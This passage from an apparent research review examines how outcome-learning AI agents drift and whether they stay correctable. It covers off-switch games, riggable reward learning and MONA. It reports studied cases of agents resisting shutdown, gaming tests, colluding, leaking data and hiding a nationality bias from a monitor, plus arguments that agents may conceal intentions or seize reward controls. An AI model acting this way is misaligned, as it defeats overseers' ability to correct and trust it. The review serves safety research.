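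Shao and colleagues' other memory experiments are closest to the purchasing agent's situation. They wrote 40 short histories of past actions and ratings, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models. On average, the models followed whatever had earned high ratings, against the interests of the user or the company, in 71.8% of cases. They never did this without the histories. In one case where reassurance had earned high ratings, the model told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a misleading pattern, so the figure measures how easily such a pattern sways a model and doesn't estimate how often one would arise.

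The researchers also let one simulated customer-service agent build its own history over 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Safety declined more gradually in two models whose weights were updated over 200 steps of self-training. A monitor that looks for a slow trend might therefore miss a sudden decline caused by memory, which a single well-rated mistake can trigger.

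### Rewarded shortcuts, alone and in a group

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied how rewarded departures from a model's training accumulate. In their single-agent test, a model could solve a mathematics problem directly, with a penalty of 0.2, or use a coding tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A right answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Because the tool's penalty was 0.5 larger, using it increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem (0.5/1.2) or 10 on a hard one (0.5/5).

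The models worked through up to five easy problems, with the results added to their prompts, and were then given hard ones. Han and colleagues had trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use the tool, one with DPO and one with GRPO.

| Model | Tool use after 0 easy problems | After 5 | Accuracy on hard problems after 0 easy problems | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
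| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The models learned a lesson that was correct for the easy problems and applied it to problems where it was wrong. A handful of results in the prompt more than cancelled the effect of the extra training, leaving both trained versions less accurate than the original. But accuracy rose and fell between rounds, and each added problem lengthened the prompt as well as adding a reward, so the test can't show how much of the change came from the rewards.

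In the group test, eight copies of a model chose at the same time whether to collude. If enough did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, each colluder lost 20%, while abstainers kept what they had. For an agent that expects success with probability p, colluding multiplies its capital by 0.8 + 0.4p on average, so colluding has a higher expected return than abstaining when p is above one half. Every agent saw what the others had done and earned, which gave it a reason to revise p.

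When success required four colluders, GRPO training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%. In one traced run with the trained model, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often dropped almost to zero by the last round. Learning from results therefore spread collusion when it succeeded and reduced it when it failed.

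Han and colleagues conclude that current alignment training gives limited protection, though one of their experiments is more encouraging. In a six-round bargaining game, agents trained with DPO to keep to their assigned side rarely broke that rule, while violations by the untrained version increased.

### How much of the change comes from outcomes

An agent's behaviour can also change just because it has been in use for a long time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with office assistants that received no scores. For example, an assistant at a medical practice might store notes on one diabetic patient and later use them in a reply to another. It would leak the notes because they resemble the new question, without any reward for doing so.

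Counting such errors over time would be misleading. When the team ran an assistant on real emails from the energy company Enron before its collapse, violations accumulated both with and without a memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore froze copies of the memory at intervals and tested each copy, and an assistant with no memory, on the same questions. On two simulated streams of about 4,000 interactions, the rate of violations caused by memory reached roughly 30% to 50% in systems that searched their whole history. It usually stayed between 10% and 20% in one that favoured recent exchanges. The team chose some of the questions because they had caused failures in a pilot, so these rates don't predict everyday use. The upward trend mostly remained when the team shuffled the interactions, which suggests that the amount of stored material was the main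 cause.

Zhao and colleagues found a different cause in agents that saved lessons from harmless tasks. On one web-browsing test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests before gaining experience and 51% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the content of the lessons was responsible. The lessons described how to complete tasks but contained little about when to stop. Saving records of refusals as well made the agents safer, but also made them refuse more harmless requests. Nobody had rewarded the agents for causing harm, but they had learned a habit of completing tasks and kept to it when they should have refused.

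*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could revise their instructions, memory or tools with paired "frozen" agents that could not. The agents' feedback covered whether they had completed a task, but never whether they had done so safely. The team then searched for tasks that the changed agent failed on safety and the frozen one passed. In the cases selected this way, the changed agents completed 47.2% of tasks, against 35.7% for the frozen ones. They failed on safety in 43.9%, while the frozen agents never did, because only cases they passed were selected. Across every version of the tasks tried in the search, the changed agents failed on safety 1,105 times in 3,435 attempts (32%) and the frozen agents 833 times (24%). Even this gap may be too large, because the search was designed to find tasks that the changed agents would fail.

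These findings all come from experiments with working models, but the figures in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) come from simulation alone. The paper simulated 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate, and projected that drift would cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and become detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they are a useful hypothesis to test but not evidence of how fast real agents drift.

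The experiments suggest that much of what people call drift would occur even if results weren't scored. Scored outcomes give the drift a direction: a record of highly rated refunds pushes the agent towards more refunds, whereas stored patient notes cause leaks more or less at random. A cleaner test would give two agents the same history, one with the real scores and the other with the scores shuffled.

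### When later training changes the weights

Developers who retrain a model on new tasks also have to work out what caused a change in its safety, because any further training can disturb earlier safety training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics and programming tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. KL-regularised fine-tuning does the same but adds a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has the model write its own answers and rewards those that a program finds correct.

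The researchers tracked 15 aspects of alignment, which gave 60 combinations of model and measure. Supervised fine-tuning moved scores by 4.96 percentage points on average and clearly changed 18 of the 60. Reinforcement learning moved scores by 1.53 points on average and clearly changed 3, all in the same model. The largest changes under supervised fine-tuning were in safety (such as refusing harmful requests), factuality, and controllability, which includes power-seeking and acceptance of correction. About half of the changes from supervised fine-tuning were improvements, so it made the models less predictable rather than uniformly worse.

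The timing of the changes varied by measure. One model that learned mathematics by supervised fine-tuning had lost 7.4 points on following formatting instructions by the first check and 11.8 by the last. Sycophancy in some cases shifted early and then partly recovered. Stopping training early would therefore not have prevented much of the damage. Under reinforcement learning, most measures stayed close to their starting values throughout.

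The method that rewarded correct answers disturbed alignment less than the method that copied them, which favours learning from results. But the reinforcement learning also included a KL penalty, which may explain part of its advantage. Flattery also can't influence a program that checks a sum. When Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable checks, the model learned to sabotage safety work. Shao and colleagues also saw safety decline in models that taught themselves by setting and solving coding tasks. However, several of those started from base models, which had not yet had the alignment training that Elcock and colleagues' models began with.

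A stronger KL penalty made supervised fine-tuning less disruptive. In two of the models, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the average shift from 4.68 to 2.29 points. The penalty keeps a model near its starting point whether a change would be good or bad, so it also removed some improvements.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tried leaving out the training examples that most damage alignment. An example's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the model's weights. The examples with large gradients were mainly questions with very short answers, where the model would normally have written much more. Training on them moved the model back towards its behaviour before alignment. The method first drops examples with unusually low or high error, about a third of each batch. It then measures the gradients of the rest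 and trains only on the fifth of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median.

The team trained three models on four harmless tasks in sequence and tested them with harmful requests after each. After ordinary training, Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, complied with 36.7% of these requests on average, compared with 10.2% after training on the selected examples and 31.1% after training on a randomly chosen fifth of the examples. Using less data therefore explains little of the benefit. With the selected examples, performance on the four tasks was about the same or better. Selecting the examples increased computing by 51%.

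In these tests a KL penalty barely helped, giving 33.5%, which seems to conflict with Elcock and colleagues' result. However, the two teams trained different numbers of weights on different tasks, and Elcock and colleagues averaged over many measures, while this figure covers only harmful requests. Neither result necessarily holds for other models. Bach and colleagues also did not test an agent that learns from outcomes. For such an agent, the filter could discard surprising results that would correct a mistaken belief, because the examples with the largest gradients may include them.

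### Memory and weights as places to learn

None of these studies gave the same model the same outcomes once through memory and once through training, so they can't show which is safer. They do give some idea of how hard each is to supervise.

Notes in an agent's memory are easier to read than changes to its weights. The office manager could open the purchasing agent's file, find the note about cheerful messages and delete it, whereas no single weight contains that lesson. Elcock and colleagues tracked seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, by measuring a model's internal activity, and the measurements changed along with the model's behaviour. Such measurements could warn engineers about problems they already know to look for, but would not show what the model had learned. Saved tools are harder to inspect than notes. In a study by Das and colleagues, a monitor that read agents'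 written reasoning caught about 90% of failures caused by changed instructions or memories, but only 55% of those caused by changed tools. The reasoning could look harmless even when the tool's code was faulty.

Resetting a memory is also more precise than restoring earlier weights. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a test in which an agent kept only a library of saved procedures between sessions, so they could compare versions and trace harm to a particular procedure. An attacker supplied some of the tasks, and in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, the harm carried over into harmless tasks in a new session. Checking procedures when the agent saved them and again when it retrieved them cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks. A developer can restore an earlier version of a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this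 discards everything the model has learned since, good and bad.

Safety testing is easier when an agent learns through updates to shared weights than when it learns through its own memory. A company that updates one model for everyone can test that model before release, as Cursor does with Composer. If a million customers each have an agent with its own memory, the company has a million different agents to test, and each changes with every note it saves. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method of questioning a frozen copy of a memory would work for any one of them, but someone would have to repeat it as the memory grows.

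Memory is again better than weight updates at limiting how far a mistake spreads. If the purchasing agent learns to flatter one manager and stores this in that manager's file, other offices are unaffected, while an update to shared weights could spread the habit to every customer at once. With memory, the spread depends on who shares the file. The medical assistant served only one practice, but one patient's details still reached another.

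## Whether an agent that learns from outcomes stays correctable

An office can delete a bad note or restore an agent's earlier weights only if the agent does nothing to prevent it. Learning from outcomes could make an agent easier to correct, because it learns from people's objections, or harder to correct, if it learns in training that people who object get in the way of its reward.

### Three safety claims

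Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience increases some risks. An agent that pursues a goal for months gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that reasons less like a human may be harder to interpret. But they also claim three safety benefits.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that an agent that learns from outcomes can adapt when a pandemic or a hardware fault changes its surroundings, while a fixed system may become unsuited to them. More importantly, the paper argues, the agent could recognise that its behaviour is causing concern or distress and change it. If a purchasing agent's late-night calls annoyed a supplier, it could learn to call in the morning. A model that has stopped learning can also respond to a complaint, but without a memory it would make the same mistake with the next supplier. The benefit depends on the complaint reaching the agent and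 lowering its reward. However, an agent that earns more reward when fewer people complain could also learn to discourage complaints.

Silver and Sutton also claim that their two-level scheme, in which users' feedback adjusts the reward function, lets people correct a bad reward function by trial and error. Suppose the reward network at first rewards the purchasing agent only for low prices. The agent buys cheap chairs, the manager reports backache, and the network starts to give weight to comfort as well. They apply this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, where they argue that signs of human concern would change the reward function before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone exploiting them.

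Finally, they claim that real-world experience takes time to collect, which may slow AI's self-improvement. Even if AI designs a new drug, for example, nobody can complete the trials overnight. The argument is much weaker for software, where Cursor can retrain its coding agent every five hours. Delay also slows correction. If a cheap chair takes a year to cause backache, the agent can collect a year of rewards for low prices before anyone knows the reward function needs changing.

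### The objection that the agent will plan around correction

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on reinforcement learning, agrees that powerful future agents will learn mostly from experience, but argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the two-level scheme would not make them safe. Developers currently train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He expects this to keep working and producing profitable products until agents plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as another obstacle. Just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its developers to switch it off might hide its intentions or copy itself to another computer.

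He also describes how an agent could exploit the reward signals. If the reward for improving a user's fitness includes steps recorded on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it includes the user's feedback, a powerful agent could force the user to give good feedback.

Byrnes tentatively interprets the scheme as a small learning system inside the reward function. Users press "good" or "bad" buttons, and the system uses their answers to set the weights on perhaps 100 signals, such as profits or body mass index. He argues that if every possible set of weights would make a powerful agent dangerous, choosing among them better does not help. This objection depends heavily on how capable the agent is. An office can safely have a present-day purchasing agent weigh price, comfort and delivery time in many different ways, because the agent has few ways to harm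 people in pursuing them.

In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes adds that penalising an agent for lying looks the same in the training data as penalising it for getting caught. Suppose the purchasing agent reports the delivery dates of 100 orders and staff check 20 of them. The agent loses 10 points for each false date they find and gains 1 for each they miss. Falsifying every date earns 80 − 200 = −120 points, so the agent does better by reporting honestly. But if it can tell which orders staff will check, it can earn 80 points by falsifying only the other 80, and so it learns to lie only about orders that staff won't check.

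### Replies to the objection

Byrnes limits his argument to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. He thinks people can take the apparent kindness of today's language models largely at face value, because the models get most of their tendencies from human text. He is therefore forecasting what may happen as training on outcomes becomes the main source of agents' behaviour, not describing agents such as Cursor's Composer.

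In the comments on Byrnes's post, a commenter suggests that developers may have to solve much of the reward-hacking problem before an agent can do very valuable work, so commercial pressure would produce tools that also help with alignment. Byrnes replies that a developer can get valuable work from a misaligned agent by controlling a reward button. The agent might earn its owner a billion dollars so that the owner will press the button after a waiting period and some checks. This would work until the agent could seize the button. Both agree that there would be reason for optimism if an agent could seize the button and chose not to.

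Another reply, which Byrnes acknowledges, is that an agent that keeps learning gets feedback when it does something new, so unfamiliar situations soon become familiar. A frozen agent cannot learn from its mistakes in this way. Byrnes makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations that the agent deliberately avoids. Both exceptions matter for correction, because an agent that disables its off switch may do so only once, and one that avoids its supervisors gets no feedback from them.

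In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers halting the updates to an agent's desires before it learns to exploit every error in the reward function. He thinks this could help, but that stopping all such updates at a set time is too crude. What the agent wanted would depend on the order of its early experiences and on how it applied old concepts to new situations.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Silver and Sutton's scheme can work as long as people notice mistakes and can still reverse them, but Byrnes expects that agents will eventually be able to prevent people from doing so. Neither side says how capable an agent would have to be for this to happen. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that he does not claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe will take an enormous amount of research.

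### The off-switch game

An agent might accept correction because it is unsure what people want and expects them to know better. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea with a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot can take an action without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action would be.

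Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a large order that is worth +10 to the office with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Ordering without permission has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to a manager who knows the order's true value, the office gets +10 when the order is good and 0 when it is bad, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is therefore 6 points better than switching off, the next best option.

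The agent then learns from hundreds of similar orders. The table shows how its reason to defer changes as it becomes more confident that the order is good. The last column gives the manager's error rate above which the agent would do better not to defer, assuming the manager is wrong equally often about good and bad orders.

| Probability that the order is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring | Highest acceptable error rate |
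|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

When the agent is 99% sure that the order is good, deferring to the manager gains only 0.2 points, so acting alone would be the better choice if waiting lost more than that. The gain from deferring is the smaller of 10p and 20(1 − p), where p is the probability that the order is good. It is largest when p is two thirds and shrinks as further evidence makes the agent more certain either way.

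This does little harm if the agent is right to be 99% sure, because it then has little to learn from the manager. The danger is overconfidence. The language model that Sarfati and colleagues tested was right about 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence. A purchasing agent with the same error would estimate the gain from deferring at 1.4 points, when the real gain is 6. Training that improves calibration can therefore help keep an agent correctable, but only if the agent's probabilities are about what the office values.

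Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × Pr(C)

U is the action's true value, and π is the probability the human allows it. E[dπ/dU] is how strongly, on average, the human's decision responds to that value, and Pr(C) is the chance the human overrules the robot's best guess. When learning reduces σ², the robot has less reason to defer. It has no reason to defer to someone whose decisions are unrelated to the action's value, so a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

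Making the agent as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. An agent that learns from consequences has another source. Suppose the purchasing agent could learn the order's true value from a harmless trial that reduces the payoff by 1 point. At the original probability of 0.6, running the trial and then deciding for itself would be worth 5 points, compared with 4.6 for deferring to a manager who is wrong 10% of the time. The agent would do better to disable the switch and rely on the trial. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this possibility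 as an important limitation of their model.

The robot in the game tries to do what the human values, whereas most training rewards a measured signal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a "no-go" result for agents that only maximise expected reward. Such an agent can either shut down, which gives it zero reward from then on, or tamper with the signal, which permanently gives it more than twice the highest normal reward. Uncertainty about the state of the world does not give it a reason to shut down.

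### An error the agent does not know about

Even an agent that tries to learn what people value may start from a faulty model of those values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how this can remove the agent's reason to accept shutdown. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a risky action is really worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1.

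In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign and the agent calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54, both better than the 1 from the safe action or the 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the human whatever it believes about θ. When θ is 1, the actual result is −50. This happens in 5% of all cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. The best possible result in any other case is 2, so people lose on average however they instruct the agent.

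More information about θ does not help, because the error is in the formula that uses it. The agent never considers that the formula might have the wrong sign. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, users' feedback could change the formula, but only if the agent did not block the change and people could survive the first loss of 50.

Carey gets a better result by programming the agent to obey a shutdown instruction regardless of what it calculates. The human orders the safe action, and shuts the agent down if it chooses the risky one. People then receive 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the other 10%, for an average of 0.9. If the shutdown mechanism is outside the network, updates to a live agent's weights also cannot erase it. But the agent may still learn to avoid situations in which people can use the mechanism, and in Carey's example this makes the average negative again.

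Rewarding the agent for shutting down causes other problems. If the reward is too large, even a correctly programmed agent shuts itself down instead of working. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the agent would have earned by continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the agent even slightly better off. He therefore wants shutdown to depend on a small piece of code that engineers can verify, so they don't have to get the agent's entire model of human values right.

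### What an agent learns from being interrupted

Supervisors sometimes interrupt an agent without wanting it to learn anything from the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of bringing boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets no reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner only wanted to keep it dry.

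Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. In a simplified example, one job earns 1 point per step and another earns 0.9, and each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the first job is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the second is worth 1.8. If a supervisor interrupts the first job at least half the time, its value falls below 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account will choose the second.

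Q-learning and SARSA both estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. If the action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move the estimate towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The discount γ, which is 0.5 in the example, reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest-valued next action, even if a supervisor forces the agent to do something else, so it still learns to prefer the job with the higher reward. SARSA uses the next action that actually occurs, so frequent interruptions lower its estimate of that job's value and it learns to avoid the job. SARSA becomes safe in this sense if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor imposed.

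Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires the agent to keep trying every action, so the probability of interruption can approach certainty only gradually. It also assumes that the reward function is correct. Orseau and Armstrong warn against deleting interrupted episodes from the training data, because this can introduce another bias. Cursor encountered this problem when it discarded examples with invalid tool calls.

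*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to other interventions, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions. Langlois and Everitt identify two ways an agent may learn to get around such controls. It can move to situations where the controls don't apply, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. Or it can change its policy to avoid triggering them, for example by appearing easy to interpret. They cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

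Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward can create both incentives, while Q-learning creates neither. But language model developers mostly use methods that adjust the policy directly, such as proximal policy optimisation and GRPO. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safe to interrupt.

Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent that ignores changes to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging itself. It also won't learn from an interruption meant as criticism. The robot in the off-switch game accepts shutdown because it treats the human's decision as evidence about what the human wants, and Silver and Sutton likewise hope that agents will learn from signs of concern. To stay correctable while learning from outcomes, an agent has to distinguish interruptions that are criticism from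 those that are not. The warehouse robot should not infer that its owner dislikes deliveries when someone carries it inside because of rain, but it should learn to drive more carefully if someone stops it because it nearly hit a worker.

### When the agent can choose what it is told to want

If people's feedback determines what an agent's goal should be, the agent may benefit from influencing that feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while maximising it. The learning process assigns a probability to each possible reward function based on what the agent has done and observed.

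A reward-learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. It is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it ends up with on average.

In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking is easier and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one only reveals it, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

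The purchasing agent would be in the same position if either the manager or the finance director could set its goal by filling in a form. If the manager wanted comfortable chairs and the finance director wanted only cheap ones, the agent could get the easier goal by sending the form to the finance director.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea with Q-learning in a small grid that contained the agent's parents, money and a stethoscope. Collecting the money gave a banker a reward of 10, collecting the stethoscope gave a doctor a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.1. If the agent asked neither parent, the learning process gave each career a 50% chance of being right. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared this agent with one whose goal was fixed by what she would have said.

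| What the parents would say | Behaviour of the riggable agent | Reward it expects | Its reward by the correct goal | Reward of the uninfluenceable agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother: banker; father: doctor | Asks the mother, then collects the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both: doctor | Asks nobody and collects the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the agent wastes steps on a question whose answer it could predict. The second case is more worrying for correction because asking either parent would commit the agent to the harder goal, so it avoids both and keeps a 50% chance that banking is right. The agent learned this by Q-learning, which shows that an algorithm that is safe to interrupt can still produce an agent that avoids having its goal corrected.

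A riggable agent may accept a loss under every goal it is considering. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right, the child still prefers to ask her, because a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker is better than a reward of 1 as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues also define a weaker property, "unriggable", which means that the agent cannot change the expected reward function. This is not always enough. In one example, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent can now get the reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

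One proposed remedy is to base the goal on what people would have said if the agent had not influenced them. For example, an agent might be told to maximise a reward that someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could forge the note. If its goal is instead whatever the person would have written if the agent had never been switched on, forging the note achieves nothing. But the designers have to specify this hypothetical situation, and the agent has to estimate accurately what the person would have written in it.

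Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". This is a serious problem for Silver and Sutton's scheme, because the ability to modify the reward function later is one of its main safety benefits. Fixing the rules for learning in advance would protect them from the agent but make mistakes in them harder to correct. The TI-ignoring form of current-reward-function optimisation is a partial solution, since it gives the agent no incentive to influence later changes to its goal.

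### What experiments have tested

These results come from mathematics and small simulated worlds. The evidence from language models is much less direct. Few if any published experiments have compared how an agent that is still learning and a frozen copy of it respond to correction or shutdown.

Elcock and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers left most of their measures of alignment, which included acceptance of correction, almost unchanged. So training on outcomes does not necessarily make a model less willing to accept correction. But the models in this study had no supervisor to influence, and stopping early would not have helped them earn a reward.

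Anthropic's experiment with exploitable coding tasks is more concerning, because standard safety training improved the model's behaviour in chats but not in agentic tasks. This resembles Byrnes's warning that correction may change behaviour only where people apply it, although the training could simply have generalised poorly, without the model deliberately concealing anything. The experiment did not compare the model with one that kept learning after release.

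Tests of finished models can show whether they resist shutdown, but not which part of their training is responsible. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found that some frontier language models resist shutdown when they have an unfinished task. An agent may therefore resist without receiving any reward after release, and freezing its weights would not remove the behaviour. Their result does not show whether continued training on outcomes would make resistance more or less common.

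*ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a test of shutdown behaviour. Researchers could use such tests to compare an agent that updates every night with a copy frozen on the first day. They would have to give both agents the same tasks, since an unfinished task can cause an agent to resist shutdown. They would also have to check that both agents understood the test, because a model in Çağatan and Zhao's experiments misread the off switch.

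Whether an agent stays correctable probably depends partly on how the system scores interrupted tasks. If an office's system records a zero whenever someone stops its purchasing agent, updates will favour whatever behaviour makes interruptions less frequent, which could be careful buying or concealment. Unlike a frozen agent with no memory, an agent that keeps learning could pick up either behaviour from an interruption, and its score for the day would be the same whichever it learned.

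## Limiting what a learning agent can optimise

When training credits Friday's reward to Monday's action, a purchasing agent can learn to hide a problem on Monday to avoid an interruption on Friday. Some designs cut such links while still letting the agent learn something from outcomes, but each loses some useful information.

### How MONA assigns credit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action counts for the reward it earns at once plus the rewards that follow it, which a discount γ may reduce:

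r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training each action on r₁ + A₁ instead. A₁ is an overseer's approval, based on an estimate of how much the action improves later prospects and given without seeing what the action led to. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

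Suppose the purchasing agent can spend Monday either measuring the office's desks or getting permission to edit the score spreadsheet. Neither action earns a reward that day. By Friday, measuring the desks leads to chairs that score 8, while the permission lets the agent record a 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a discount favours getting the permission, by 10 to 8. Under MONA, the manager rates both actions on Monday. If they give 3 points for measuring the desks and 0 for getting a permission that seems to serve no purpose, training favours measuring, even if the manager doesn't suspect tampering.

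MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to get the reward. So an agent that already has the permission on Friday can still gain by changing the score, because that takes a single step. The MONA paper uses the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its immediate situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but nothing later. It could therefore still learn to win approval for a bad plan by describing it misleadingly.

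### Three test environments

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In a coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests, regardless of how much they covered, and for the share of its own tests that the code passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to show any improvement.

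After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs, the MONA agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests it never saw. Both agents were trained with the same reward scheme, but only the ordinary agent's choice of tests was reinforced when its code later passed them.

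In a loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers rewarded accepting every Welsh applicant and rejecting every English one, and built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision only 70% of the time. A rewarded decision earned 1 point and any other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

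The ordinary agent exceeded this limit, although a monitor that penalised references to nationality almost never detected any. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored close to the honest maximum, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

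The monitor did not drive the agent to hide the information. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded nationality in the tone of the summary. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, suggests that earlier safety training had made the agent reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates from the original team's released data and adds new runs with a less reliable overseer.

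| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with classifiers that had learned from past episodes which moves tended to lead to intended behaviour and which to cheating. These runs showed no cheating, but that is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at most things has little opportunity to cheat. The runs also lasted no more than 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and longer training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one.

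An experiment by the original team is more encouraging for agents that already misbehave. The team started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and after training with MONA it did the task as intended.

### The cost in performance

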